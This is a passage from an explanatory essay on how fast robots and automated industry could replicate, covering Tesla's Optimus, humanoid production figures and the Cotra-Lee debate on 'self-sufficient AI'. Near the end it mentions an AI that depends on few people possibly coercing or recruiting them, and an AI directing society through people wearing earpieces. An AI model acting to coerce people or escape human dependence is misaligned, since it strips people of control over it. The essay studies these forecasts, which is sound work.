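| Methods of 2017, everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| Methods of 2017, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Methods redesigned around robots | 4 to 8 months |
| Advanced solar power, after decades of engineering progress | 10 days to a month, for the energy supply alone |

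Some of the savings in the fourth row come from removing offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, and others come from building equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy outgrows it early in its working life. Binder also finds that some old methods would become worthwhile again. A steel mill of 1947 needed far more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, which is an advantage when robots supply the labor.

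A reader of Part 3 proposes speeding up replication by making everything smaller, since many industrial processes run five times as fast at a fifth of the size. The reader estimates that a miniature self-copying machine shop would double every five weeks, but concedes that electric motors, which robots use heavily, don't follow this rule.

These rates are all for an economy that has already reorganized around growth. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after full automation begins, and another two to double again. So the first doubling, which matters most for how much time people have to react, would also be the slowest.

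One of Binder's readers argues that the most advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because their factories are extremely complex and take a long time to build. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that starting more factories at once can make up for long construction times. This reply may hold for industry as a whole, since many machines can run on older chips. It is less convincing for an AI takeoff, which would depend on the chips that are hardest to make.

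### Musk's recursive loop

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, expects the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, to start this loop. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, the host pointed out that making a million robots takes the manufacturing capacity that Musk wants the robots to provide. "You can close that recursive loop pretty quickly," Musk replied, and he agreed that a small number of robots would be enough to begin. He thought production might then reach tens of millions a year. In a post that Shaikh (2026) quotes in *Elon Musk Says Tesla's Optimus Can Build Civilization On Any Planet*, Musk called Optimus "the first Von Neumann machine", meaning a machine that can copy itself from raw materials.

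Musk's estimate of what the robot can do is much more modest. He guessed that the third version of Optimus could take over 10 to 20 percent of the human work in a Tesla factory, perhaps more. If robots do 20 percent of the work, the same staff can produce at most 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much. Growth then stops until Tesla hires more people, which Musk expects it to do, or the robots learn to do more.

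Binder applies the same arithmetic to a nearly automated economy. If people have to do only one task in 20, the workers robots replace can move to that task, and production can grow 20-fold before labor runs short. The loop is therefore weak when robots do a fifth of the work and powerful when they do nearly all of it, and much depends on how long that transition takes.

### Robot production in late 2026

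Musk's timetable has slipped. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla was trying to build a few thousand Optimus robots that year. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that, as of Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, the company had not disclosed any verified robots from its new production line. Tesla announced the start of production in Fremont, California, in October. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) reports a target of 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* notes that Tesla has not published how many it has built. In early December, EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) still gave the end of 2027 as Musk's estimate for large-scale production.

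Chinese companies are ahead in volume. Interesting Engineering identifies Unitree as the largest humanoid maker. Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* describes a production line in Foshan that assembles a humanoid every 30 minutes, with a target of 10,000 a year.

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated world production for Epoch AI:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
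|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. They move through the physical world in enormous numbers, but they don't build more vacuum cleaners.

The humanoids' six-month doubling is faster than that of Binder's automated economy, but it isn't evidence of a self-improvement loop, because people run the factories and outside investors pay for them. Denain and Rivière also warn that the trend starts from a tiny number, and that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. The humanoids in factories are mostly in trials. McKinsey reports in *Humanoid robots* that most run for two to four hours on a charge, while a shift lasts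 eight to 12, and expects this to confine them to pilot projects until batteries improve or workers can swap batteries quickly. Binder gets a six-week payback by assuming that a robot works all 8,760 hours of the year.

The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are the reducers in its major joints, which are sets of precise gears that trade a motor's speed for force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. A typical one needs six of the planetary type, which carries heavy loads, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, that would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière expect reducer makers to expand, since the work doesn't need the extreme precision of chipmaking. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful.

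Magnets are another weak point. Musk said on the podcast that American rare-earth ore travels by train and ship to China, where companies refine it, make it into magnets, fit the magnets into motor parts and send the parts back. He wants Optimus to build refineries in the United States, so the robot would have to help secure its own supply of parts. Optimus contains roughly 10,000 unique parts, according to The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*, and Musk says no existing suppliers make them.

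A sudden breakthrough in robot ability would raise production, but only after a delay. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, although converting a car plant can take less than a year. Denain and Rivière think that if demand exploded at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

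They also looked at past emergencies. During the Second World War, American fighter plane output went from growing by a factor of 1.25 a year to growing by a factor of 2.8. The fastest case on their list was American synthetic rubber, whose output grew by a factor of 4.65 a year, doubling about every five months. Building that industry from almost nothing still took four years. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only once many capable robots are already at work.

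### Can AI do without people?

A complete loop would have no people in it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, calls this self-sufficient AI. If every human died, the AI systems could still run the mines, factories and power plants they need, and keep growing in number. In Asterisk, she puts the chance of this within ten years at better than even. Timothy Lee, the delivery-robot sceptic mentioned earlier, puts it at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

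Much of their disagreement is about whether today's humanoids are limited more by their bodies or by the AI that controls them. Cotra thinks the AI is the larger problem, so better AI could make existing designs useful. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough. Inference Magazine also argues that the bodies fall short, and it compares robot hands with human ones. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while the two robot hands it describes have 17 and 94 touch sensors. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, but NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry only 9, and the Shadow hand, which its makers advertise as the world's most advanced, can carry 4. Musk told the podcast that the hand is harder to engineer than the rest of the robot combined.

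Better AI would help design a better hand, but as Inference Magazine points out, engineers would still have to test whether an artificial skin survives a month of hard use.

Still, hands may be less of an obstacle than these numbers suggest. Binder points out that people who have lost their hands farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. People have also handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the 1940s. A reader of the Inference essay adds that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours. If a person can do a job through a clumsy machine, the machine's body is evidently good enough for that job. Factories could also bolt tools directly onto robots' arms.

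Lee's argument about repairs is harder to answer. A robot isn't worth much if a motor in its elbow fails after a week and it has to go back to the factory. The growth formula shows why. If the $40,000 of yearly output also has to pay for replacements, and the equipment lasts L years on average, the growth rate becomes

g = Y/K − 1/L.

If the robots last three years, the fleet takes about 25 months to double instead of 12.5. If they last 18 months, the fleet only replaces itself, and with any shorter lifespan it shrinks. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists durability among the problems Tesla has not solved.

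Lee also doubts that the AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much depends on what particular workers know about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it's profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

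Lee and Cotra agree that the last few tasks could keep many people employed. Lee expects specialized robots to do 95 to 99 percent of a job while a person loads the parts or fixes the machine. Those people have to be on site, for example at a mine in Chile. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to track that number as it falls, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce or recruit them.

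### Which comes first

In most of these forecasts, capable AI comes before the robots. Binder's industrial explosion starts with an AI that can do any remote job, and Binder reasons that such an AI could also operate a robot. GPT-6 Astra's results with robot arms support that order. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish feedback loops that improve software, chip technology and chip production, and expect the software loop to close first and the chip production loop last.

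A capable AI could act on the physical world without robots by directing people. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill make this the first phase of the industrial explosion, followed by machines that copy themselves and then by manufacturing that places individual atoms. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots could affordably do everything people do. He hopes nobody would put up with it.

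Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software in parallel, with chip factories as an early target because AI companies already want more chips than manufacturers can supply. In that case, robots could speed up a takeoff already under way. She also thinks a superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and direct laboratory work on tiny self-copying machines, some of them partly biological.

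Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for runaway growth is stronger for industry than for software. One reason, suggested by Binder's calculation, is that software progress needs new ideas, which may get harder to find, while a second robot factory can be a copy of the first. The copy still takes months to build, and somebody or something has to be able to run it.
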